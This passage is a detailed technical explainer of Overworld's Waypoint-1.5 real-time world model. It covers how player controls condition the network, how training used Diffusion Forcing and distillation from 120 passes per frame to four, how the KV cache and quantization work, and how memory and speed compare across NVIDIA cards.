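This design also takes little compute. The program has to compute W₂c only once per fusion layer on each pass and can add it to all 512 tokens. The controls never become tokens, so they don't lengthen the sequence that attention has to process.

When the player touches nothing, all 259 numbers are zero. This is still useful information, because the scene should then stay still or continue on its own. Overworld also trains the network to work without knowing the controls, by removing them at random from some examples. In the code, a learned list of 2,048 numbers replaces the missing controls. The network can then make one prediction with the controls and one without, and Overworld uses the difference for guidance, which strengthens the response to the player.

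The network predicts each latent frame from the earlier frames and the player's current controls. Rajpal and colleagues summarize it as p(zₜ | z₍<ₜ₎, c₍<ₜ₎), the probability of latent frame z at time t given the earlier frames and the earlier controls c. Taken literally, this formula would delay every key press by one latent frame. It should include cₜ, because both their description of play and Overworld's code supply the current controls with the frame in progress. Earlier controls influence the new frame indirectly, through the stored frames they helped produce.

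### What happened to text prompts

World Engine still contains the parts that fed typed descriptions into Waypoint-1's network. Google's UMT5-XL text encoder converts up to 512 tokens of text into lists of numbers, and extra attention layers in some of the blocks let the picture tokens use them. A description such as "a medieval village" could therefore influence every frame as long as the player kept it.

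Rajpal and colleagues write that Waypoint-1.5 is conditioned on earlier frames and controls "rather than free-form text". The parameter count supports this, because a single text-conditioning layer would add about 17 million parameters at this network's width, and the published total has no room for one.

Overworld's material is unclear about whether Waypoint-1.5 accepts text prompts. The download page lists only pictures, video, keyboard and mouse as inputs, yet the sample program on the same page passes the model the prompt "An explorable world". Overworld's *World Engine Documentation* says that the library generates video from text prompts, but this may refer to the older models that the library also supports.

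A setting in the model's configuration determines whether World Engine uses text prompts. If text is on and the developer supplies no prompt, the program uses "An explorable world", the same phrase as in the sample. If text is off, the program doesn't load the text encoder and passes only the controls to the network. A developer who then tries to set a prompt gets an error message that misleadingly describes text conditioning as enabled.

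The sample program instead goes through Hugging Face's Diffusers library, which evidently accepts the prompt argument without an error. But in Overworld's network code, a block without a text layer ignores any text it receives, so the prompt in the sample is most likely a leftover from Waypoint-1 with no effect on the picture. A developer could check by generating the same scene twice with identical random noise and controls but different prompts. If the frames match exactly, the network ignores the text.

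Rajpal and colleagues don't explain why they removed text from the network. Removing it means that the player's computer no longer has to hold a text encoder, and that Overworld could train on its recordings without writing captions for them.

Typed requests can still shape a world through the separate layer that prepares its starting material, but the text affects only the opening frames, which drop out of the context window after about eight and a half seconds. A player who wants rain halfway through a walk can't type the word into the network. A program would have to insert a picture with rain in it, and the network would continue from there.

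## Training: from 120 passes per frame to four

Overworld trained this network in two stages. In the first, the network learned to remove noise from recorded game footage. This produced a working world model, but it needed about 120 passes for each latent frame and had not been trained to continue from frames it had generated itself. In the second stage, Overworld used this slow model as the teacher for a faster copy, which trained on its own output and needs four denoising passes per frame.

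### A separate noise level for every frame

Ordinary video generators are usually trained on clips with the same amount of noise added to every frame, and the network cleans up all the frames together. But a playable model has to produce one frame from pure noise when the frames before it are already finished. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso et al., 2024) proposed giving each frame its own random noise level, and Overworld used this method for the first stage of training.

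The method treats noise as a partial mask. A frame without noise is fully visible, a frame of pure noise is fully hidden, and anything in between is partly visible. By training on sequences that randomly mix noise levels across frames, the network learns to fill in what is missing from whatever is visible. Play is one such mixture, since the past frames are visible and the current frame is hidden.

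Rajpal and colleagues draw the noise level of frame i as

σᵢ = sigmoid(uᵢ), with uᵢ ~ N(0, 1).

Here u is a random number from the normal bell curve, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. About 73 per cent of the levels fall between 0.25 and 0.75. The training program then draws fresh noise ε, one random number for each number in the latent frame, and mixes it with the clean frame x:

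x_σ = x + σ(ε − x).

The mixture lies on a straight line from the clean frame (σ = 0) to pure noise (σ = 1). The network has to predict the direction of that line, called the velocity:

v* = ε − x.

The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Suppose three consecutive frames from the forest path get noise levels of 0.15, 0.52 and 0.88. The table tracks one number from each latent frame, using made-up values for the picture, the noise and the prediction.

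| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Clean value x | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Noise ε | −0.60 | 0.40 | −0.90 |
| Network's input, x + σ(ε − x) | 0.76 | 0.74 | −0.65 |
| Target velocity, ε − x | −1.60 | −0.70 | −2.10 |
| Predicted velocity | −1.50 | −0.90 | −1.60 |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The loss for these three numbers is 0.10. Frame 3 is almost all noise, so the network can predict it well only by using the controls and the noisy versions of the first two frames. This teaches it to continue a scene. The network trains on all 192 latent frames of a full clip in one pass.

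The three noise levels are taken from a diagram by Rajpal and colleagues that contradicts their equations. The diagram uses a uniform distribution, which the equations don't, and it reverses their scale, so that 0.15 would mean 15 per cent picture and 85 per cent noise. Overworld's program for running the model uses the scale in the equations, but you can't tell from it which distribution the company used in training.

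Chen and colleagues used Diffusion Forcing to train a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on footage of *Minecraft* and a maze game. The network could continue a video stably for 1,000 frames, far longer than its training clips. It broke down quickly when they instead trained it with clean past frames or with one noise level for the whole clip.

They stabilized these long videos by labelling the generated past frames as slightly noisy, which makes the network rely less on their details. The benefit was easier to measure in their robot experiment, in which an arm had to swap two pieces of fruit. The arm succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, and in 76 per cent when the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera and labelled those images as noisy. With a model that had to treat the disturbed images as accurate, it succeeded in 48 per cent.

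Overworld did something similar with its pretrained model, which kept past frames at a noise level of 0.15 while generating the next one. Training matched this situation only loosely, although Rajpal and colleagues describe it as "directly mirroring" it. Their formula gives only about 4 per cent of training frames a noise level of 0.15 or less. The network would practically never see a training example in which every earlier frame in the local window is that clean, so it has to generalize from noisier histories.

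Overworld trained the attention layers and MLPs, which hold most of the weights, with NorMuon at a learning rate of 0.001. NorMuon is an optimizer, an algorithm that uses the loss to update the weights. It rebalances each update to a table of weights so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Overworld used the more common AdamW for embeddings, biases and other small items, at a tenth of NorMuon's learning rate.

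### Sixty steps, each computed twice

If the network could predict the velocity exactly, one pass would be enough. In frame 3 above, moving back along the true line gives −0.65 + 0.88 × 2.10 = 1.20, the clean value. But many clean frames could have produced the same very noisy one, and minimizing the squared error leads the network to predict their average. If the forest path might bend left or right, the average is a blur of both. The program therefore moves a short distance along the predicted line, computes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner frame, and repeats. Each step narrows the possibilities, and the pretrained model typically takes 60 steps.

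The steps are not equally spaced. Overworld applies a "shift" of 3, which Rajpal and colleagues say concentrates the steps at low noise levels, where the network refines details. The usual formula does the opposite. In the version that Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, use for their own model, a shift of k turns an evenly spaced level σ into

σ′ = kσ / (1 + (k − 1)σ).

With k = 3, the halfway point moves from 0.5 to 0.75, and three quarters of the steps are above 0.5. Most of the computation would then go into the layout of the frame.

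Guidance doubles the number of passes, because each step needs one prediction with the condition, such as the player's controls, and one without it. Sixty steps therefore take 120 passes per latent frame, or 1,800 a second for video at 60 frames per second.

No home computer could run 120 passes per frame in real time. On an RTX 5090, the finished model takes 9 milliseconds to run five passes for each latent frame, so 120 passes would take about 216 milliseconds, more than three times the 67 available.

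For the teacher in the second stage, Rajpal and colleagues give a guidance formula with two conditions:

v̂ = v∅ + 15(v_ctrl − v∅) + 2(v_ctx − v∅).

The first term, v∅, is the prediction without conditions. The other two add 15 times the effect of the controls and 2 times the effect of the context (the past frames). If the three predictions for one number were 0.50 without conditions, 0.54 with the controls and 0.60 with the context, the result would be 0.50 + 15 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.30, more than twice any of them.

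A weight of 15 is high compared with the 3 that Huang and colleagues used to strengthen the effect of text prompts. Overworld may need a higher weight because a key press changes little in a fifteenth of a second, so the two predictions are nearly the same. Rajpal and colleagues don't explain the choice or report results with other weights.

The formula also doesn't match their count of 120 passes. Its three terms each come from a different prediction, so 60 steps would take 180 passes. A count of 120 fits ordinary guidance with two predictions, which they describe for running the pretrained model. They may have used the longer formula only in the second stage, where the teacher doesn't have to run in real time.

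They also don't say how the teacher makes a prediction without past frames. They describe dropping the controls at random during training, but don't mention dropping the past frames. Diffusion Forcing offers a way to do this, because replacing the past frames with pure noise hides them.

### Errors that feed on themselves

A faster graphics card would speed up the 120 passes, but it would not fix the pretrained model's other fault, a mismatch between training and use that researchers call exposure bias. In training, the past frames always came from recordings, with some artificial noise. In play, the model generates every past frame after the seed frame. If one frame of the forest is slightly too green, the next frame builds on it and may be greener still. A minute of play takes 900 such predictions in a row.

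The random noise in Diffusion Forcing prepares the network for imperfect past frames, but it doesn't resemble the model's own errors, which are systematic, like a colour cast or a gradual blur. *Causal-rCM* (2026), which compares training methods for this kind of video generator, also says that noise added to real video doesn't match the faults that build up in generated video.

Huang and colleagues measured the damage with 1.3-billion-parameter versions of Wan, an open video generator, that made five-second videos. Some versions generated three latent frames at a time and others only one, which requires three times as many successive predictions. On VBench, a benchmark that scores video quality and the match to a text prompt out of 100, the Diffusion Forcing version scored 82.95 with three frames at a time and 77.24 with one. The teacher forcing version, which trained on clean past frames,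 fell from 83.58 to 80.34. Waypoint-1.5 also generates one latent frame at a time, which is the harder case.

Diffusion Forcing did worse than teacher forcing in both comparisons, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. The two experiments differ a lot in network, footage and length of video, so neither settles which method would have been better for Waypoint-1.5. Rajpal and colleagues report no test of their own.

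### Training on generated frames

Self Forcing, the method of Huang and colleagues, addresses exposure bias by making training resemble play. The network being trained, called the student, generates a frame in a few steps, stores its keys and values in the KV cache, and uses them to generate the next frame. If the third frame is too green, the student has to generate the fourth from it, and the loss penalizes further drift.

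A recording can't serve as the training target for such a rollout, because once the student's path turns left where the recorded one turned right, all later frames will differ from the recording, even if they are good. The loss has to measure whether the generated video is plausible. Overworld uses Distribution Matching Distillation (DMD) for this, as Huang and colleagues do in their main experiments.

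Two shortcuts reduce the computation needed to generate whole videos during training. The student uses only four denoising steps, and the training program calculates gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) for only one step per frame. The program randomly chooses how many steps to run for each video, so that every step gets some training. Training with DMD took Huang and colleagues about an hour and a half on 64 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips.

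Their student scored 84.31 on VBench when generating three latent frames at a time and 84.26 when generating one, so the extra predictions barely lowered the score. DMD alone doesn't explain this, because the single-frame version scored only 80.56 when they combined DMD with Diffusion Forcing instead of the student's own rollouts.

These results are for videos no longer than those in training. Rajpal and colleagues write that Self Forcing "directly eliminates" the mismatch that causes drift, but other research suggests this is too strong. Huang and colleagues still saw quality fall in much longer videos, and *Rolling Forcing* (2025) reports severe build-up of errors beyond the training length. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), colour shifts and blurring occur even without the mismatch, so it can't be the only cause. Overworld warns on the download page that long rollouts may drift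 or collapse.

Rajpal and colleagues don't give the length of their training rollouts. They list Self-Forcing++, a later method for minute-long videos, as an influence but don't say what they took from it.

### Why two scores are better than one

DMD uses three networks. The student generates the frames. The teacher is a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and its guided predictions define what the student should produce. The critic keeps training on the student's latest frames so that it represents the student's current output.

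Both the teacher and the critic provide a score, a term from statistics for the direction in which a noisy frame would become more probable. A denoising network can supply it because its estimate of the clean frame shows where the probable frames are. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, the version of DMD that Overworld cites, write the score as

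s(x_σ) = −(x_σ − αμ(x_σ)) / σ².

Here μ is the network's estimate of the clean frame, and α is the clean frame's share of the mixture, which is 1 − σ for Overworld.

The training program adds noise to a frame from the student and gives the same noisy frame to the teacher and the critic. When it subtracts one score from the other, x_σ cancels out:

s_teacher − s_critic = α(μ_teacher − μ_critic) / σ².

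The student's output should therefore move towards the teacher's estimate of the clean frame and away from the critic's. The added noise spreads out both sets of frames until they overlap. Without it, the student's early attempts might look so unlike game footage that the teacher's score would be meaningless.

The subtraction comes from the quantity that DMD tries to reduce, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's distribution p_S and the teacher's distribution p_T:

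KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = E[log p_S(x) − log p_T(x)], averaged over the student's frames x.

A score is the slope of a log probability, so the slope of the expression in brackets is s_critic − s_teacher. Lowering the expression means moving each frame in the opposite direction, s_teacher − s_critic. The program then works backward through the student to find the weight changes that would move its output that way.

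The teacher's score isn't enough on its own. Suppose, for example, that the brightness of the teacher's frames follows a bell curve with a centre of 0 and a spread of 1. The student's frames are too bright, and their brightness follows a curve with the same spread but a centre of 0.5. For each curve, a frame's score is the centre minus the frame's brightness.

| Student's frame | Teacher's score | Critic's score | Difference |
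|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Brightness −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

Applying the difference between the two scores darkens both frames equally, which moves the student's whole range to the right place. The teacher's score alone would darken the first frame and brighten the second, and with enough repetition would push every frame towards the same average brightness. Once the student's distribution matches the teacher's, the two scores cancel and the student stops changing.

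DMD can still reduce variety. The formula averages only over frames the student produces, so it penalizes implausible frames heavily but barely penalizes the student for leaving out plausible ones. As *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) explains, a student with few steps can lower its loss by turning different starting noise into a narrower set of typical pictures. In Waypoint-1.5, this might make the rooms behind different doors look more alike. Overworld has published no test of this.

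Because the teacher's predictions already include guidance, the student learns to produce the strengthened response to the controls in a single pass. But this builds the guidance weight of 15 into the student, so a developer who finds the controls too weak or too strong can't simply change it.

Overworld's choice of teacher may be a weakness. Huang and colleagues used a model with 14 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of their student, that processes a whole video at once. Such a teacher can detect when the end of a video no longer matches its beginning. Overworld's teacher is the same size as the student and predicts each frame from earlier ones. If the student generates those earlier frames, as the method seems to require, the teacher has to predict from frames unlike its training data. If their colours have gradually shifted, it might predict a shifted frame too.

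Yin and colleagues also found that a student that learns only from a teacher can't correct the teacher's mistakes, so they added another network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. Their one-step image generator then outperformed its teacher on a standard benchmark. Rajpal and colleagues don't mention such a network.

### Keeping the critic up to date

The critic has to model the student's current output, which keeps changing during training. Yin and colleagues found that when the critic falls behind, training becomes unstable and the average brightness of the images fluctuates. They solved this by updating the critic five times for every student update.

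*SenseFlow* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that that remedy worked for image generators with 0.8 and 2.6 billion parameters but not for ones with 8 and 12 billion. It describes two additions that stabilized the larger models, and Overworld uses both.

The first is Implicit Distribution Alignment (IDA). After each update of the student, IDA blends a little of the student's weights θ into the critic's weights ψ:

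ψ ← λψ + (1 − λ)θ.

With λ = 0.99, for example, the critic's weights move one per cent of the way towards the student's. The blend makes sense because both networks have the same structure and both remove noise. In tests by Ge and colleagues, IDA was enough to make training of the 8-billion-parameter model converge.

The other addition, Intra-Segment Guidance (ISG), helps the student take large steps. Waypoint-1.5's largest step goes from a noise level of 0.75 to 0.3. To train it, the program picks a random level in between, say 0.5. The teacher takes the frame from 0.75 to 0.5, and the student continues from there to 0.3. The student also goes from 0.75 to 0.3 in one step, and the loss penalizes the difference between the two results. The student thus learns to include in its large step some of what the teacher does at the levels the student skips. Ge and colleagues needed both additions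 for their 12-billion-parameter model.

Waypoint-1.5 has 1.28 billion parameters, within the range where frequent critic updates were enough for image models. But it generates long sequences, which may be harder to keep stable. Rajpal and colleagues don't show what happens without IDA or ISG, and they don't publish λ or the number of critic updates.

### Many frames in one training pass

The student has to generate a rollout one frame at a time because each frame depends on the last. Calculating gradients separately for every frame would add a lot of work, so Overworld packs two copies of the sequence into a single pass. One copy contains finished frames that serve only as context. The other contains the frames the student is learning to denoise, and only these produce gradients.

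A mask controls which tokens can use which. For a sequence of three frames it works like this:

| Tokens in | Context frames they can use | Current frames they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Context frame 1 | 1 | None |
| Context frame 2 | 1, 2 | None |
| Context frame 3 | 1, 2, 3 | None |
| Current frame 1 | None | 1 |
| Current frame 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Current frame 3 | 1, 2 | 3 |

Current frame 3 can't use context frame 3, because context frame 3 is a finished copy of the same frame and the student could just reproduce it. With the mask, each current frame has the same information it would have during play.

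The table corrects one detail in the paper. Rajpal and colleagues write that current-frame tokens use "only" tokens from their own frame, which would cut them off from past frames. They presumably mean that a current frame can't use *other current frames*, since the context copy would otherwise have no purpose.

They call the technique "sequence-packed teacher forcing". The name is confusing, because teacher forcing normally means training on recorded history, but here the student generates the history. Most likely, the student first generates a rollout without gradients, and the packed pass then processes all its frames together.

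The packed sequence is twice as long, so the technique uses more memory to make fewer passes. The time saved is unclear. Huang and colleagues calculated gradients during the rollout itself, without a special mask, and their training steps took about as long as those of methods that process all frames in parallel.

In both versions, gradients don't flow back into earlier frames. The student can learn to make a good frame from a flawed history, but it gets no direct signal to make early frames that help later ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit what their model learns about long stretches of video.

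### The four remaining steps

The finished model removes noise in four passes, at noise levels of 1.0, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.3, and ends at 0. In Overworld's inference code, each pass predicts a velocity v and moves the frame along it to the next level:

x ← x + (σ_next − σ)v.

The table uses frame 3 from the earlier example, with a clean value of 1.20 and noise of −0.90, and assumes that the student always predicts the true velocity of −2.10.

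| Pass | Noise level before and after | Share of the distance | Value after the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 → 0.9 | 10% | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.9 → 0.75 | 15% | −0.375 |
| 3 | 0.75 → 0.3 | 45% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.3 → 0 | 30% | 1.20 |

The first two passes cover only a quarter of the distance, while the image is still mostly noise and the network is settling the frame's layout. The third pass covers almost half. Applying the shift of 3 to four equal steps would give noise levels of 1.0, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5. Overworld uses the same levels except for the last, which it lowered to 0.3. Rajpal and colleagues don't explain why.

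On each pass, the models of Yin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues estimate the clean frame and then mix in fresh noise for the next pass. Overworld's program adds no noise after the start, so the same starting noise, history and controls should always lead to the same frame. It also no longer adds noise to past frames, because the student trained on clean ones.

Rajpal and colleagues calculate the saving as follows. Building guidance into the student halves the 120 passes to 60, and cutting 60 steps to four saves another factor of 15:

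120 / 4 = 2 × 15 = 30.

They call the reduction from 120 passes to four a 30-fold "total inference speedup", but this is a ratio of pass counts, not a measured time. It also leaves out the extra pass that stores each finished frame in the KV cache. If the pretrained model needs that pass too, the ratio is 121 to 5, or about 24. With three predictions per step, as in the teacher's guidance formula, it would be 181 to 5, or about 36. Decoding latent frames into pictures takes the same time in every case.

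### What Overworld hasn't published

Rajpal and colleagues don't compare the student's picture quality with the teacher's. Overworld could do so by running both models from the same seed frames with the same recorded controls, then having people rate the videos without knowing which model made them. The student might well score higher on longer videos. In the single-frame tests by Huang and colleagues, the four-step Self Forcing model beat both slow models that had trained on recorded history. But their student had a much larger teacher, and VBench doesn't measure how well a model follows keyboard input.

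Overworld also hasn't published ablations, which are tests that remove one part of the method at a time. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much Self Forcing, the larger dataset and the longer context window each contribute to Waypoint-1.5's stability.

The company also gives no figure for training compute, but a rough estimate is possible for the first stage. At the larger picture size, 100,000 hours of footage contain 5.4 billion latent frames, or about 2.8 trillion tokens. One pass through them would take about 3.5 × 10²² operations, counting the usual six per parameter per token plus those needed for attention. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 25,000 hours, so 64 of them would take about 16 days. The true figure could be several times higher if Overworld went through the footage repeatedly, or lower if it did part of the training at the smaller picture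 size.

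## Running the model on a home computer

To make the trained network playable, World Engine must keep the weights and recent history in the graphics card's memory and produce a new latent frame every 67 milliseconds.

### One latent frame, step by step

A session begins with the seed frame. The autoencoder compresses four pictures at a time, so one picture isn't enough. *Waypoint-1.5 Support* (lapp0, 2026), the change that added the model to World Engine, repeats the picture four times. The resulting latent frame represents a fifteenth of a second in which nothing moved. A developer with real video could supply four consecutive pictures, which would give the network some motion to continue.

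World Engine then runs the transformer on the compressed seed frame at a noise level of zero. It discards the output, because a clean frame needs no correction, and keeps only the keys and values. The storage pass for each generated frame works the same way. Overworld's code freezes the cache during the four denoising passes, so that they can't change the stored history, and unfreezes it for the storage pass. After decoding, World Engine returns the four pictures to the calling program.

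That program has to decide which inputs to send for each latent frame. A reviewer of lapp0's change, philpax, asked whether to bundle the inputs from the last four displayed frames or send only the current frame's inputs and lose the other three quarters. The discussion contains no direct answer. Bundling is closer to the training data, where each snapshot adds up all the mouse movement since the previous one. The sample program in Overworld's quickstart guide bundles all the key presses since the last call.

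The four pictures arrive together, so the program also has to space them out. If it displayed them immediately, the player would see a short burst of movement and then a pause. The reviewer suggested showing each picture for a quarter of the time it took to generate the group.

Rajpal and colleagues write that after the seed frame, "subsequent latents are generated in groups of 4", which contradicts their description of the model as producing one latent frame at a time. In the code, each call creates noise for exactly one latent frame, which supports the second description. According to the documentation in lapp0's change, the model "generates 4 frames for every controller input", so the groups are almost certainly four rendered frames. If they were latent frames, the player's input could change the video fewer than four times a second.

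### The ring buffer

Each of the transformer's 24 blocks has its own store in the KV cache. In the 18 blocks that use the last second of video, the store has 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. Overworld's code divides each latent frame's number by 16 and puts the frame in the slot that matches the remainder. Frame 20, for example, goes into slot 4 and overwrites frame 4. Programmers call this a ring buffer because writing returns to the first slot after the last. Stored frames don't have to move when a new one arrives, and the cache takes up no more memory after an hour than at the start.

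The six long-range blocks, which store only every eighth frame, keep the seed frame (frame 0) until frame 128 overwrites it, about eight and a half seconds into the session.

Each store also has one slot outside the ring for the frame in progress. The patches of that frame use each other's keys and values, which change with every denoising pass. World Engine overwrites this slot on each pass and does not change the ring until the frame is finished.

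Overworld trained the final model to continue from clean frames, so unfinished frames would make a poor history. After the first pass, a frame still has a noise level of 0.9. Even the fourth pass starts with a frame at a noise level of 0.3, and the frame is clean only after the program applies the fourth correction. The program therefore can't skip the extra pass by keeping the keys and values from the fourth one.

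The ring stores only clean frames, which Rajpal and colleagues say avoids "error accumulation from noisy context". These frames have no added noise, but they still contain the model's own errors.

Because the cache holds the session's visual history, a program can save a world by saving the engine's state. lapp0's change added functions for these "game checkpoints". A player could save in front of a door, look inside, then reload the save and open the door again. The room might be different the second time, since the program would start from new random noise.

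### Fixed execution graphs

A PyTorch program normally sends operations to the graphics card one at a time. One pass through 24 blocks takes hundreds of operations, and at 75 passes a second the card can sit idle between instructions. World Engine reduces this overhead with PyTorch's compiler, which merges neighbouring operations, times several versions of the most time-consuming ones and keeps the fastest version of each. It then records the result as a CUDA graph, a fixed sequence that an NVIDIA card can replay on a single command.

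World Engine compiles the four denoising passes together as one function and the cache-writing pass as another. A recorded sequence works only if the sizes and memory locations stay the same, so the program reserves the whole ring at the start, masks the slots it hasn't filled yet, and copies each new set of controls into the same place in memory. The user has to wait while the program compiles, and switching to the other picture size means compiling again.

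Because there are only a few fixed noise levels, Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.patch_model* calculates their scales, biases and gates when the model loads, then looks them up during play. A level outside the list causes an error, so a mistaken change to the schedule won't produce subtly wrong pictures. The code also joins each attention layer's query, key and value tables into one, which replaces three multiplications with a single larger one.

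### INT8 quantization

Overworld distributes the weights in BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. World Engine can convert most of them to INT8, which uses whole numbers from −127 to 127 and takes half the space. It also has to convert the tokens that it multiplies by those weights. For a token x, the usual method is

s = max|x| / 127, q = round(x / s),

where s is a scale and q is the list of whole numbers that replaces x. If the largest number in a token is 2.54, the scale is 0.02. A value of 0.613 becomes 31, which stands for 0.62, while a value of 0.006 becomes zero and disappears. The card multiplies the whole numbers and then uses the scales to convert the result back.

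INT8 is faster than BF16 because the card reads half as many bytes of weights on each pass, and NVIDIA's RTX cards can multiply INT8 numbers faster. World Engine sets the scales for the weights once, but calculates a new scale for every token on every pass, so an unusually large value reduces the precision of only its own token.

Overworld's *Source code for world_engine.quantize* shows that the conversion covers only the linear layers, which multiply tokens by tables of weights. The KV cache stays in BF16.

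*Adds support for int8 w8a8_gemlite quantization* (anm-ol, 2026) proposed INT8 on 20 March, less than three weeks before the release. The proposal included several software libraries for the multiplication, and lapp0 replied that "only gemlite works". World Engine now uses gemlite, which tests different settings on the player's card and saves the best ones for the next start. Overworld's documentation also lists an 8-bit floating-point format for the RTX 40 series and later, and a 4-bit one for NVIDIA's newest generation. World Engine doesn't quantize the model by default, so developers have to choose one of these formats themselves.

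Rajpal and colleagues measured INT8's speedup but not its effect on image quality. The effect may be small in a single frame, but rounding errors enter the stored history and carry over into later frames. A fair test would compare long sessions with the same seed frame, starting noise and controls in both formats.

### How much memory it needs

At two bytes each, 1.28 billion weights take up 2.56 GB. For every latent frame in the 720p model, the cache needs

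24 blocks × 2 (keys and values) × 16 heads × 64 numbers × 512 tokens × 2 bytes = 50.3 MB.

In Overworld's published code, the cache takes up 2.26 GB, of which 1.4 GB is never used. The six long-range blocks each reserve room for 129 frames but write to only 17 slots, 16 for the ring and one for the frame in progress. If every block reserved just 17 slots, the cache would take up 0.86 GB. This code is from an older build than the one released with Waypoint-1.5, so Overworld may have fixed the waste since.

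The table compares these estimates with the results that Rajpal and colleagues report for the RTX 3070, a card with 8 GB of memory.

| | 720p BF16 | 720p INT8 | 360p BF16 | 360p INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.56 GB | 1.28 GB | 2.56 GB | 1.28 GB |
| Cache, as coded | 2.26 GB | 2.26 GB | 0.57 GB | 0.57 GB |
| Total | 4.82 GB | 3.54 GB | 3.13 GB | 1.85 GB |
| Result on the RTX 3070 | Out of memory | Ran | Out of memory | Ran |

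Rajpal and colleagues attribute the failures to 8 GB being too little to hold both the BF16 weights and the cache. By these estimates, it can hold both with more than 3 GB to spare. At 360p, the BF16 weights and cache should need less memory than the 720p INT8 version, which ran on the same card. The weights alone can't be the problem either, because Overworld's code loads them onto the card in BF16 before converting them to INT8.

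Something else must have used several gigabytes. The autoencoder is probably too small to account for that much. The compiler needs working memory while it times its alternatives, and the recorded graphs reserve some too. A software fault is also possible, since the history of lapp0's change includes an entry called "fix: VRAM explosion" (VRAM is the graphics card's memory), and Rajpal and colleagues don't say which build they tested. The RTX 3060, which usually has 12 GB, ran both models in BF16, so the requirement was probably between 8 and 12 GB.

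Biome's stated minimum of 16 GB is higher still. On the same page, Overworld says that "most cards from the last 5 years will run the model", although many of those cards have only 8 or 12 GB. The RTX 3070 results suggest that 8 GB can be enough with INT8, at least for World Engine on its own.

### World Engine, Biome and Overworld.stream

By default, World Engine accepts and returns pictures at 720p or 360p, and converts them to and from the smaller format that the network uses. The 1280 by 720 pictures it returns have therefore been enlarged.

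Biome adds game-like features, including a menu of starting scenes, a pause screen and settings. It runs World Engine in a separate server process, which can be on another computer, so someone with a powerful desktop can play on a weaker laptop in the same house.

Overworld released Biome 1.0.0 on 9 April 2026, the same day as the model, and two test versions on 24 April. According to Overworld's *v1.1.0-rc2*, the second test version, players can record their sessions, reassign keys and play offline once Biome has downloaded the model. They can also create starting scenes from typed descriptions, but this needs extra graphics memory and is off by default. Both test versions support gamepads. The direction pad stands in for the W, A, S and D keys, so a gamepad can work with a model trained on keyboard input.

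The test versions also fix a timing fault that occurred when the server got too far ahead of the display. The release notes don't describe how this affected players, but a growing queue of finished frames would make the controls feel slow, because the screen would show the results of older inputs.

Overworld.stream also runs World Engine, but on Overworld's computers, so visitors need a constant internet connection and can't modify the software. With a local copy, a developer can save checkpoints or replace the controls.

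### Mac, Windows, Linux and AMD

Overworld advertised Mac support in its press release, but in the announcement on its website that day, it said that the 360p model would "eventually" run on Apple Silicon Macs. GamesBeat repeated the press release's claim, and The Decoder reported that the software now ran on Mac and Windows "for the first time".

At the end of April, Biome's page listed Windows and Linux but no Mac version, so Mac owners had to use Overworld.stream. The test versions of 24 April didn't add Mac support. In late June, Overworld's download page for the 360p model still listed Apple Silicon support as coming "soon".

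| Computer | Options for local play, as documented between April and June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Windows with an NVIDIA card | Biome, with an installer |
| Linux with an NVIDIA card | Biome, as a single downloadable file |
| Windows or Linux with an AMD card | No version of Biome; World Engine lists AMD support but gives no instructions |
| Mac with Apple Silicon | No version of Biome; support "soon" |

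Biome supports Linux, though the press release doesn't mention it. Its test versions include the programming tools that World Engine needs to compile the model, so Linux users no longer have to install them separately.

Overworld's documentation is contradictory about AMD and Apple hardware. On its *world_engine* page, Overworld advertises optimized versions for NVIDIA, AMD and Apple Silicon, but its installation guide covers only CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. It lists all three quantization formats only for NVIDIA cards. Triton, which generates code for the graphics card, is in the package list only for Linux and Windows.

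A developer may still be able to run the model on an AMD card under Linux, because PyTorch has an AMD version that accepts much of the same code. Overworld provides no guide for this, and the model would probably run in BF16. Rajpal and colleagues tested ten graphics cards, all from NVIDIA, so they give no performance figures for AMD or Apple hardware.

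## How fast it runs, and on which graphics cards

Overworld has published two sets of speed measurements for Waypoint-1.5, and they disagree. Rajpal and colleagues timed both models on ten NVIDIA cards and labeled the results as latent frames per second. The 720p model's download page lists three results, labeled only "FPS". The table shows six of the ten cards.

| Card | 720p INT8 | 720p BF16 | 360p INT8 | 360p BF16 | Download page (720p) |
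|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 111.40 | 66.28 | 346.64 | 277.52 | 72 INT8, 56 BF16 |
| RTX 4090 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 275.84 | 207.52 | None |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 59.68 | 39.96 | 270.48 | 178.56 | None |
| RTX 3090 | 37.36 | 21.60 | 188.44 | 116.12 | 30 INT8 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 31.92 | 17.72 | 162.08 | 85.68 | None |
| RTX 3060 | 15.76 | 8.80 | 81.88 | 36.76 | None |

The paper's table lists 111.40 frames per second for an RTX 5090 running the 720p model in INT8. If the table's label is right, each of those counts as four rendered frames, so the card produces 446 rendered frames per second, about six times the 72 on the download page. The paper cites a web page visited on 10 June, two months after the release, so faster software could explain some of the gap. But if the table counts rendered frames, its figures are only 18 to 55 per cent higher than the download page's.

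### Latent frames or rendered frames

The limits of the hardware offer a way to check the label. Each weight that the network applies to a token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one pass through the 720p model takes about

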